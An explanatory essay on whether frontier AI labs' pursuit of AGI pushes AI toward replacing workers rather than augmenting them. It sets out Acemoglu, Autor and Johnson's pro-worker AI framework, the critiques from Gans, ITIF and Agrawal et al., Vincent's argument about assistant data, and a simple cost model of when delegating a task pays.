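# Does the pursuit of AGI decide what AI is used for, and can a lab steer its uses toward helping workers?

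## General-purpose models, AGI, automation and augmentation

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. People can use a single general-purpose model for many different tasks, most of which its maker never chose. Several of these labs say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Economists, computer scientists and the labs' own leaders disagree about whether that aim pushes AI towards replacing workers, and about how much influence a lab has over what customers do with its models.

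### From training to use

A lab first trains the model that ends up answering customers' questions for an online shop. At this step the lab decides nearly everything, including the data, the amount of computing power and the training tasks, but it does not usually set out to make a model for customer service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems get "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as labs add computing power and training tasks. On that account, a model gets better at handling complaints as it gets better at law, code and translation.

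Labs do make narrower choices, though. Amodei describes how, with each release, companies measure what the model does well and badly, collect tasks that show a weakness, and train the next model on them. Customers also report weaknesses, so a shop whose support software keeps mishandling refunds may have a small influence on the next round of training.

The lab then builds its own products on the model. The most familiar is the chat window, such as ChatGPT or Claude, where a person types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Another is the agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a Second Thoughts essay on the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the software that turns a model into an agent an "agent harness" and gives two coding products as examples, OpenAI's Codex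 and Anthropic's Claude Code. The lab's designers decide how often such software stops to ask the user, and what the user sees while it works. This step has grown in importance. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), describe a first phase of research toward AGI, a second in which OpenAI became a product company, and a third, now beginning, in which the larger job is turning capability (what a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that) into tools people can use.

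Other companies can also build the model into their own software through an interface called the API. Anthropic (2026), which regularly publishes data on how people use its Claude models, treats traffic on its chat service as mostly from consumers and traffic on its API as mostly from businesses. On the API, the lab sets prices, chooses which models to offer and writes a usage policy that forbids some uses and allows others only under conditions. Within those terms, customers do much as they like. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises users "very broad latitude" and gives harm as the reason for limits, from catastrophic harm down to "corrosive societal effects". He does not name the replacement of workers among the harms. He discusses livelihoods separately, under prosperity, where he suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models.

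A lab has little information about what happens to its model's output after the model produces it. Anthropic uses a sample of a million API transcripts, but the transcript of a reply about a refund may not show whether a person read the reply before it was sent.

A software firm now builds the shop's support tool on the API, and the shop switches it on. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the legal names for these parties under the European Union's AI Act. A company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name is a "provider". A firm that integrates a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", whether it made the model itself or gets it from someone else under contract. A "deployer" is an organisation or person using the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. In the broader sense that matters for this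 dispute, a deployer is any business or person that puts a model to a particular use.

The software firm and the shop together decide most of what a support worker would care about. The firm decides whether the model's reply appears on the worker's screen as a draft or goes straight to the customer, though the shop may get to choose this in the settings. The shop's managers decide how many chats to send to the software, how many support workers to keep, and what to do with any time saved. The worker accepts, edits or ignores a draft, and the customer may ask for a human.

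Companies do not always keep to one place in this chain. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced AI deployment companies earlier in the year, together with private equity, consulting and IT services firms. That brings the labs closer to decisions that used to belong to the customer alone. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because once a lab publishes the trained parameters, anyone can run the model without its consent and the lab can no longer enforce its terms by cutting off access.

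### What the labs mean by AGI

The dispute centres on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" implies that a person need not stay involved while the system works. "Outperform humans" sets workers' performance as the standard to exceed, and "economically valuable work" is, more or less, whatever people get paid for. The definition covers only what a system can do, so a company could in principle build AGI and use it only to advise people. OpenAI also commits in the charter to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, but leaves open how much influence it will have.

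In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) quote the charter's definition of AGI to explain why workers' pessimism about AI is understandable. Two pages later they describe AGI as "machines that exceed all human capabilities", a much stronger standard than outperforming humans at most work.

OpenAI has also described AGI in different ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a 2024 page on its website, uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Altman's principles of April 2026 keep AGI in the company's mission but don't define it. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki set the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which sounds more like a tool that someone uses than a highly autonomous system.

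Definitions from elsewhere vary even more. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, takes its earliest example from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. That paper described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled human. Some definitions set the threshold at $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. METR defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work on its own as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that last for months.

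Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working remotely at a computer. It could work on a task for days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would", and the computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Which definition is used affects the argument about workers. On METR's definition, a lab that pursues AGI is aiming for the capability to automate most office work, so critics need no further evidence of its aim. If AGI means being smarter than people, critics need a separate argument that pursuing it leads to replacing workers. The charter's wording falls somewhere between the two. Altman and Pachocki reject the most extreme reading: "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." However, the first of their three main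 goals is an automated AI researcher, and they think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

### One support desk, two designs

Automation means using AI to do a task that a person would otherwise have done. Augmentation means using AI to make a person better at a task while they stay engaged in it. Customer support has a documented case of each.

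Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a GPT-based assistant that suggests wording to technical support workers during live conversations with business customers. The worker decides what to send. *Talk Less, Verify More* (2026), a paper on AI assistants in companies, reports that the study covered over 5,000 support workers and found an average productivity gain of 15%, with the largest gains among the less experienced. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that productivity was measured as problems resolved per hour, and notes that the pattern is consistent with the AI passing on the practices of more capable workers to the others.

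The second paper's research team also ran a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, with less encouraging results. AI help could improve the conversation with the customer without improving how well the problem was resolved, and it disrupted the workflow of the best performers. The term "augmentation" refers to who stays engaged in the work, so a job can be augmented without the worker gaining from it.

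Klarna, a Swedish payments company, instead put an assistant in direct contact with its customers. OpenAI, which supplies the technology, reports that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, in early 2024, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It says the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time human agents and that customers were about as satisfied as before. These are a vendor's claims about its client, and the figure of 700 describes an amount of work, not a number of dismissals.

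Both systems used OpenAI's technology. Klarna's assistant probably ran on a later and stronger model, which may explain some of the difference between them. The rest comes from the software around the model and from what the buyer wanted the system to do.

AI support tools range from those that draft replies for a worker to bots that run unattended. A support worker who approves every draft with one click, hardly reading it, is only nominally engaged in the task. Further along this range is delegation, in which a person hands the AI a whole task and judges only the result. Two people can also disagree about whether the same tool automates or augments because one is thinking of the task and the other of the job. Software that writes up the case notes after each call automates the notes, but it may augment the worker by leaving more time for callers.

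Anthropic classifies individual conversations. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, iterates on a task or gets feedback, and as automation if the user hands the task over. In its November 2025 sample, augmentation made up just over half of conversations on the chat service, while automated use dominated the API. The company also scores "AI autonomy", the degree to which users leave decisions to Claude. These measures help track how people work with a model, but they cannot show whether an employer later hired fewer people, and Anthropic cautions that it is not always clear how conversations on its chat service relate to changes in the real world.

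Acemoglu and colleagues ask for more than augmentation. They define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the five kinds of technological change they distinguish, only the creation of new tasks unambiguously meets that standard. The support assistant shows why the standard is hard to meet. By letting novices resolve problems almost as well as veterans, it helps the novices and the employer, but it may well weaken the veterans' claim to higher pay.

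### The question in two parts

One part of the dispute is whether the labs' goal influences which uses appear. For example, would employers now have different tools to choose from if OpenAI and Anthropic had set out to build the best possible assistants for nurses and electricians? The other part is whether a lab that prefers augmentation can bring it about, given how much software firms, employers and managers decide after the model leaves the lab.

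Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. A lab's goal might heavily shape its models, yet the lab might have no influence over the people who buy them. Or the goal might make little difference to what a model can do, because any very capable model would end up with much the same skills, while the lab's products and dealings with customers have some influence on how employers use those skills.

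Acemoglu and colleagues argue that pro-worker AI gets too little investment because firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it, and because an ideology that ranks AGI above every other aim in computer science strengthens this preference. In *augmentation is a data flow problem*, the computer scientist Nick Vincent doubts that anyone can build a model that assists workers but cannot replace them, because the same ability often serves both purposes. He looks to rules on data, ownership and deployment to protect workers. Amodei expects the market to produce both cost-cutting and expansion whatever any one company prefers, but thinks an AI company may have "some room to steer" its business customers towards doing more with the same number of people, which might buy some time.

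## The view that pursuing AGI turns AI toward replacing workers

Acemoglu and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in their February 2026 paper. They treat the pursuit of AGI as only one of several reasons why companies invest too little in pro-worker AI. Acemoglu (2026) restated the view for general readers in July, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

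The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and must pass federal exams before working unsupervised. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for them.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator puts cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat and gives the wearer instructions. Anyone who can handle basic tools and follow directions can service a plane with it. Its developers hope eventually to replace the wearer with a robot, but pay falls long before that, even if airlines hire more people to do the job, because an airline has no reason to pay a mechanic's wage for skills it no longer needs.

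The AMT Assistant, named after the mechanics and technicians who use it, needs a trained user. The mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and the software suggests tests and repairs, advises on regulations and fills in the paperwork. It can help mechanics take on harder faults, and juniors learn faster by practising on simulated cases. Senior mechanics may not welcome it, since novices can now compete for some of their work.

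AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them once they start. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the newcomers don't take work from anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that this situation is unusual and temporary. In a few years the trainees will be the established workers, and a better version of the tool would bring in new workers to compete with them.

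### Five kinds of technological change

The example rests on a theory that expertise is valuable when it is both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people from colliding, but a crossing guard needs a few days of training at most and earns about $40,000, while a controller needs years and earns about $145,000. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they affect the value of expertise and labour's share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital.

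| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Creating new tasks | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |
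| Levelling expertise | Device that reads blood oxygen from a fingertip | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

The effect of better tools on workers is rated only "ambiguous" because of prices. An electrician with an electric wire stripper can wire more rooms in a day, but if the price of wiring falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less. The effect of automation depends largely on which task the machine takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

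New tasks are different because they create demand for expertise that nobody had before. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues believe this flow of new work is the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero. They distinguish new work from more work of an existing kind. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the skills were already abundant and the pay was low.

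They describe new-task technology as creating "only winners", which seems too strong given their own evidence. Since 1980, much of the new work in the United States has been in professional, technical and managerial occupations, while automation took jobs mainly from factory and clerical workers, few of whom could move into the new work. New-task technology may therefore not help the people automation has displaced.

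Under this scheme, the Automator is pure automation and Liftoff is pro-worker. The Assistant, like most real tools, is a mixture. It lets mechanics attempt repairs they couldn't do before, and it also narrows the gap in expertise between junior and senior mechanics.

### Why companies would build too little of it

More capable workers produce more, so one would expect companies to want pro-worker tools. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such tools may be infeasible, or less profitable than other uses of AI, but they doubt that this fully explains why companies don't pursue them more.

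The argument begins with the firms that buy AI. A manager in conflict with a union may prefer software that makes staff easier to replace, because it weakens the union's bargaining position. Managers can have a similar motive without a union. If only a firm's own experienced staff know how to make its hit product, they can earn more than they would elsewhere. Economists call this premium a rent, and managers can capture part of it for shareholders by making the staff replaceable. Work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggests that firms do direct automation at high-rent tasks. A firm may even gain from automation that lowers its total output, as long as the share going to managers and shareholders rises enough to outweigh the loss.

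Developers then build what those buyers want. The large AI companies have learned to make automation software and sell it to businesses, and start-ups that build on their platforms or hope to be bought by them have reason to do the same. Pro-worker tools may take years of investment, and workers may not want to learn them. MIT Sloan, reporting on a panel that included Acemoglu, adds that a good assistant for an electrician or a teacher needs data from that line of work and high reliability, and that general-purpose models come with neither.

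Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the ideology favouring AGI influences which projects companies, researchers and funders choose, though they say little about how this works inside a lab. They also mention that an organisation expecting AGI within a few years has little reason to build tools for workers whom AGI would soon make unnecessary.

If every lab stopped pursuing AGI, much of the pressure to replace and control workers would remain. The buyers' motives and the start-ups' dependence on large platforms would exist even if nobody had proposed AGI, and so would workplace surveillance, which Acemoglu and colleagues regard as far more harmful than automation. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, uses AI in Colombia to analyse video from cameras in its employees' homes, and managers receive a screenshot when someone eats at the desk.

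The point about expectations depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If AGI is near, a company that declines to build tools for mechanics is making a sound decision, and it would be odd to call that a market failure. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and that AI is not ready to automate most expert work, because an automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful, while an assistant does not. But if automation usually disappoints, the companies that buy it should lose money and look for something better, and the paper twice concedes that the market might correct itself in the longer run. Their argument seems strongest for a period in between, when AI can replace some workers badly or cheaply and companies have already committed to automation.

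### Imitation, collaboration and Tool AI

In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), a Stanford economist who later co-wrote the study of support workers, adds a political reason to worry. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human. People whose knowledge a firm cannot do without can insist on a share of its earnings and a say in how it is run. They lose this leverage once firms can copy that knowledge into machines they own. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but the recipients would have little power to stop a later government from ending the arrangement. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power would have no way to improve their position.

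Brynjolfsson also explains why people drift into automating human work. A professor choosing a project for a graduate student knows that a task is possible and useful if humans already do it, but has no such assurance about a task nobody has ever performed. Managers like to replace workers with machines one task at a time because labour is usually their largest cost and they can easily compare the machine with the person who did the task before. Policymakers encourage them through the tax system, which favours companies that install machines over companies that hire, as the economist Michael Spence explains in Stanford's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution*.

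Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating humans is wasteful. If an engineer in ancient Greece had automated every job of the day, the Greeks would have had leisure and unlimited clay pots, but nothing like modern living standards or health, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

He does not quite object to AGI itself, however. He notes that AGI, taken literally, would solve any problem that any human, animal or machine can solve, which is not human-like at all. He would like more machines that do what no person can. By his reasoning, the problem with OpenAI's charter definition is its benchmark, the work that people already do for pay.

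In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue that a tool's design can keep it from helping workers. James Manyika is a Google executive, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry. They describe an experiment in which MIT researchers gave radiologists an AI diagnostic tool called CheXpert. The tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists often overruled the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. Autor and Manyika blame the developers' goal of automating the reading of scans, which led them to build software that ignored patients' histories and gave doctors a verdict to accept or reject, with no way to discuss it.

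Cockpits contain both systems that fly the plane and tools that help pilots fly it themselves. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged, and a startled crew, out of practice at flying by hand, faced many warnings at once. The crash killed everyone on board. A heads-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines have found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing systems.

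If Autor and Manyika are right, a lab that tries to replace experts and falls short does not produce a good assistant for workers as a by-product, so the lab's aim matters a great deal. But the evidence comes from narrow systems such as CheXpert, which could not take in a medical history or answer a question. Current general-purpose models can do both. Autor and Manyika's view that AI will not be ready to fully automate expert work for most of the next decade is also a forecast, made in August 2025, and they expect the boundary between automation and collaboration to move as models improve.

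Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies want AGI in particular because only AGI can replace workers one for one, while ordinary AI can make them more productive. He thinks the companies expect that customers will not pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool but will pay that much to replace an employee. Labour costs are a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so even a fraction of them would bring in trillions a year. He says that companies seldom discuss this motive in public, which makes his claim hard to check.

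Aguirre proposes that AI development stop at what he calls Tool AI. He wants governments and companies to rule out systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable, because he thinks the danger lies in that combination. Systems with one or two of those properties would still be allowed, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go and can do nothing else. In the chapter *Engineering the future* he argues that such tools would provide almost everything people want from AI. Since we already have physicists and biologists, he thinks we should give them better instruments.

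Aguirre's main concern is that people will lose control of AGI, and the effect on jobs is secondary. He thinks companies would replace many fewer jobs outright without AGI, but he still considers "huge labor displacement" probable over a period of years and thinks some form of basic income or assets will likely be necessary. His proposal to close off AGI altogether goes further than that of Acemoglu and colleagues, who want to change incentives and leave AGI research legal.

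### The same technology, used differently

Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure where the industry's effort goes, and they say that no authoritative estimates exist. They base their claim that companies neglect pro-worker AI on "anecdotal evidence" and an "informal assessment". In the Brookings edition, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of the working-paper edition they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", a wording that fits the evidence better.

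They also concede that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" and describe it as a different vision of how to use the same technologies. Two workplace apps illustrate this. Empowerment Companion, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, prompts cleaners through their work orders, shows them instruction videos and uses computer vision to check that they have finished. Amazon uses the Amazon Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps differ little technically. They count the Companion as potentially pro-worker because its makers want to support the cleaners' independence, but say they cannot predict whether employers will find it more profitable to use the app to control workers.

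The labs pursuing AGI produce large language models, which are the main component of some of the tools that critics of that pursuit want more of. This weakens the link between AGI and harm to workers. Empowerment Companion runs on a large language model, as does the Electrician's Assistant, which Schneider Electric developed to help electricians and engineers diagnose faulty equipment. The Electrician's Assistant reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Both tools are among the paper's five examples of pro-worker AI, as is a simple chatbot that handles phone calls for couriers with hearing loss.

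A defender of the paper can answer that someone still has to turn a component into a finished tool. That means gathering the trade's own data, designing the software and persuading employers to buy it, and few will do so if the best engineers and most of the money go to automated workers. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs evidence on the labs' training and spending, which anecdotes cannot supply.

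### Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the definition is at fault. Autor uses "expertise" to mean a capability that few people have. A technology that expands workers' capabilities makes those capabilities less scarce and so, Gans argues, tends to make them less valuable. He finds it paradoxical to ask for AI that both expands capabilities and raises their price.

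Gans's main example is his own job, teaching. Teachers give people skills that others already have, which makes education a technology for levelling expertise. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, and universal schooling took away their advantage, but nobody concludes that it was bad for workers. Gans adds that people cannot tell in advance which category a tool will fall into. For example, the classroom assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop might give teachers more sophisticated work, or it might allow many more people to teach.

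Gans would start, as economists did with pollution, by asking what cost the market leaves out, and he does not see how the proposed policies follow from any such failure. The nine policies are to promote pro-worker AI in health care and education, build AI expertise in government, direct research grants towards pro-worker AI, hold prize competitions, even out the taxation of labour and capital, enforce antitrust law, give workers a voice, protect them against unpaid use of their expertise in training AI, and loosen occupational licensing. Gans thinks the authors would want these policies anyway. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, takes up his critique and adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs.

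The paradox is less serious than it looks, because scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. The number of data scientists rose from almost none to a quarter of a million while their pay stayed high, because demand for their work was growing too. Acemoglu and colleagues call the effects of levelling ambiguous, not bad, and their licensing proposal would help newcomers by letting nurse practitioners with good tools do some of the work of doctors. By their logic universal schooling would also be ambiguous, because it ended the scribes' pay premium. They could still think it an excellent policy, since they say in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" are not always the same. But the label is easy to misunderstand, because most people who hear that a technology is not unambiguously pro-worker will take it as a criticism.

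Gans's demand for a market failure can also be met. US law taxes companies more heavily for hiring people than for buying algorithms to do the same work. Managers who automate to capture rents can reduce the economy's output. And Brynjolfsson describes a harm much like pollution. When people lose their work, their families and towns suffer part of the damage, including addiction and crime, and the employer bears none of it. Governments could act on such problems without deciding which tools are pro-worker. For example, they could tax hiring and software equally and let companies choose their own tools.

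The remaining objection to policies that require officials to pick tools, such as grants, prizes and public purchasing, is that a tool's effect on workers can depend on how they use it. One of the paper's own examples is an AI search feature that almost 80% of US patent examiners had used by June 2024 to find earlier inventions resembling the one under review. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it pro-worker if examiners use it to make deeper comparisons than they could before, and labour-saving if they only get through their existing work faster. Nobody could have settled that by inspecting the software. A lab that wanted to favour pro-worker uses of its model would face the same problem. The field's devotion to AGI does not meet Gans's test either, because it is a belief about what is worth building and not a cost missing from a price.

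### Whether automation leaves workers worse off

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a polemic from a Washington think tank, rejects the aim as well as the definition. ITIF argues that much of the rise in living standards came from doing old tasks with less labour, and that a standard that rates the tractor only "ambiguous" must be wrong. It cites US government figures on people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66% had found new work, rising to 74.5% among those aged 25 to 54, and most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. It also points out that many of the jobs in question are unpleasant.

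These figures show that losing a job seldom means permanent exclusion from work, but Acemoglu and colleagues claim that displaced workers' expertise loses its value, not that the workers never find another job. About a third of these people were also without work, though some had probably retired. The figures cover job losses of every kind, in an economy that still had plenty of other work to offer. Some past transitions were much harsher. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, and British wages recovered only as railways, offices and new kinds of factory created new tasks. ITIF makes a better point when it says that the pro-worker test leaves out consumers. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that driverless taxis may be safer and more convenient than human drivers while ending the drivers' trade.

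In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make a more careful case in reply to Brynjolfsson and to earlier work by Acemoglu. They argue that automating one person's skill can augment many others. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps now give that knowledge to anyone, so taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but millions of people can earn money by driving. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar change in the United States, where the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. They conclude that ride-hailing is not pro-worker, though it opened the occupation to many entrants. The two groups agree on most of the facts but give different weight to incumbents and newcomers.

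Agrawal and colleagues support their argument with a small model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's. Making a product takes two tasks in equal amounts. Anyone can do task 2, but only skilled workers do task 1 well. Each worker has two hours to sell and can earn *w* per hour elsewhere. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who spend an hour on each task, produce one unit and earn between 2*w* and 1. Now suppose an AI can do task 1 at a cost of *c* per unit, and dividing the work between AI and human wastes a fraction *β* of the output. Every worker, skilled or not, can then spend both hours on task 2 and produce 2(1 − *β*)(1 − *c*) after paying for the AI. If firms compete hard enough for workers, all of that goes to wages.

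For example, if *w* is 0.3, *c* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.3, an unskilled worker who earned 0.6 outside the industry now earns 0.84 in it. A skilled worker, who may have earned as much as 1, also gets 0.84. With two unskilled workers for every skilled one, workers as a group gain, and pay becomes more equal. If every worker is skilled, as Acemoglu assumed, adopting the AI could cut workers' total pay, and the outcome is Brynjolfsson's trap.

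One result in the model, which comes from a paper Gans co-wrote, supports the other side. Even when the AI costs too much to be worth adopting, firms can use the option of adopting it to bargain down skilled workers' wages. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute a similar motive to managers who buy automation.

The workers' gains in this model depend on task 2, which the AI cannot do. AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it would leave few such tasks, and AGI as METR defines it would leave almost none in non-physical jobs. Agrawal and colleagues give good reason to think that automating a particular scarce skill can help most workers, but their result does not carry over to a machine that does both tasks more cheaply than workers can.

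## The view that makers of general models cannot choose the uses

Many people in and around the industry conclude from cases like the patent examiners' search feature that the maker of a general-purpose model has little say in whether it replaces workers. Their arguments vary in strength. Vincent argues that a model needs much the same skills to assist a worker as to replace one. A simple cost calculation suggests that people will hand over more whole tasks as models improve, whatever the labs intend. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the entire economy, go furthest, arguing that economic pressure makes full automation inevitable.

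### One skill, two uses

AI executives often say they want to build AI that augments people rather than replaces them. Vincent likes the idea but has seen few firm commitments behind it. The most direct commitment would be an "augment-only" rule built into the model, but he doubts such a rule is technically coherent.

A model writes the same refund reply whether a support worker will read it or the shop's software will send it straight to the customer. A rule that the model may only assist workers, not replace them, would therefore depend on the software firm truthfully reporting how the replies are used. The lab could train the model to write worse replies, but that would also make it less useful to support workers.

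Vincent adds that replacement becomes easier once someone redesigns the workflow around the model. Suppose support workers send almost all of the model's drafts about delivery dates unchanged. Managers can then let those replies go out unread and keep a smaller team for refunds and complaints. The model stays the same, and the lab may never learn of the new workflow. Gans similarly objected to sorting tools into categories in advance, and Vincent in effect extends that objection to the models themselves.

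Vincent writes only that the same ability "often" serves both to assist workers and to replace them, and the overlap is incomplete. A system that works unattended has to recover from mistakes and recognise when to stop, while an assistant can leave both to its user. An assistant also needs qualities that a replacement does not. CheXpert, for example, read scans better than most radiologists but failed to help them. Vincent expects more research on interfaces to produce better assistants, but denies that these alone will prevent replacement.

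So the argument holds against a lab that hopes to sell a strong assistant without also giving customers the means to replace workers. It doesn't rule out a lab making its model better at assisting workers than at replacing them, or the reverse.

### Records of assisted work

Vincent also thinks assistants may speed up the replacement of workers. When a claims handler corrects an AI draft, the correction records a judgement that may not be written down anywhere else. If the AI company or the employer keeps these corrections and a record of how each claim turned out, it can use them to train and test the next model, which then needs less correction from the claims handler. Models tend to be weak where data is scarce, and assistants produce data in those areas. The worker's bargaining power falls even though the first tool augmented the work.

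Programming offers the clearest evidence that assisted work leaves useful records. *AgentPack* (2025) is a dataset of code changes people made with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Researchers could already gather terabytes of ordinary code changes, but considered only a few gigabytes useful for training. Changes made with agents often come with much fuller descriptions than programmers write on their own. In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a January 2026 post on his Data Leverage newsletter, Vincent argues that coding sessions also generate valuable feedback, so users do extra "data labor" for the company whose agent they use. He calls the post speculative because much about how companies build these agents is unknown.

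Labs and users can both interrupt the path from assistant to replacement. A lab can decide not to keep the data. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an announcement by the makers of Grok Build, a coding agent, that they had switched off default retention for all users from 12 July and were deleting the coding data they had stored. In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes*, Vincent describes how people can reduce, stop or redirect the data they generate, and suggests that withholding data used for evaluation may be especially powerful in the short term.

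The records also have to contain enough information to train a model in the skill. Labs have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, because software can check the answers. A lawyer's edits to an AI draft show what the lawyer changed, but not whether the client was better off, which may not be known for years. Vincent gives no case in which a model trained on an assistant's records replaced the assistant's users. He also expects people to keep valuing human presence, accountability and care to some extent.

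Vincent's account is plausible, and it fits the finding that the support assistant seemed to pass on the best workers' practices. But it's an odd argument that labs are helpless, because a lab decides whether to keep its users' data. A lab that deletes its copies still can't stop employers from keeping theirs. Vincent himself concludes that augmentation can last only if workers keep some control over what happens to the records, through data rights or collective bargaining.

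### When handing over a task pays

Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours. Running an AI on it costs *c*, converted into hours of that person's time, and checking the result takes *v* hours. The AI succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, the person throws the result away and does the task from the beginning. Delegating therefore costs *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average, against *h* for doing the task alone, so delegation pays when

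*c* + *v* < *p* × *h*.

If a task takes four hours, checking takes half an hour, and the running cost is 0.1 hours, the left side is 0.6. If the AI succeeds one time in ten, the right side is 0.4, and the person loses 12 minutes on average by delegating. If it succeeds half the time, the right side is 2, and the person gains an hour and 24 minutes on average. The break-even success rate is 15%, so people may sensibly delegate to a system that fails most of the time if checking is quick.

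The lab's intentions don't appear in the formula. If a lab trains a model to be a better adviser and the model also gets better at finishing tasks alone, *p* rises and more people delegate.

The formula rests on strong assumptions:

- The check catches every failure, and failures do no other harm.
- A failed attempt is worthless, although in practice a half-right draft often saves some time.
- Checking takes equally long whether the result is good or bad, and *v* includes the time spent writing instructions.
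- The person loses nothing by not doing the task, such as practice or knowledge of the case.
- The alternative is doing the task without any AI.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because the same model can usually also help the person do the task. The break-even rate changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Person's own time (hours) | Checking (hours) | Running cost (hours) | Break-even success rate |
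|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15% |
| An assistant already halves the person's time | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% |
| A rule requires three hours of checking | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 78% |
| A specialist needs only 24 minutes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Never pays |

Delegation still leaves a person to check the work and redo the failures. Suppose an uncaught error takes *L* hours to fix. An employer then saves time on average by skipping the check when (1 − *p*)(*L* − *h*) < *v*. If *L* is 10 in the basic example, that happens once the AI succeeds about 92% of the time. A worker whose tasks are easy to check might therefore become a reviewer quite early and lose the reviewing work much later. Where errors are more serious, as in medicine, the reviewer stays longer.

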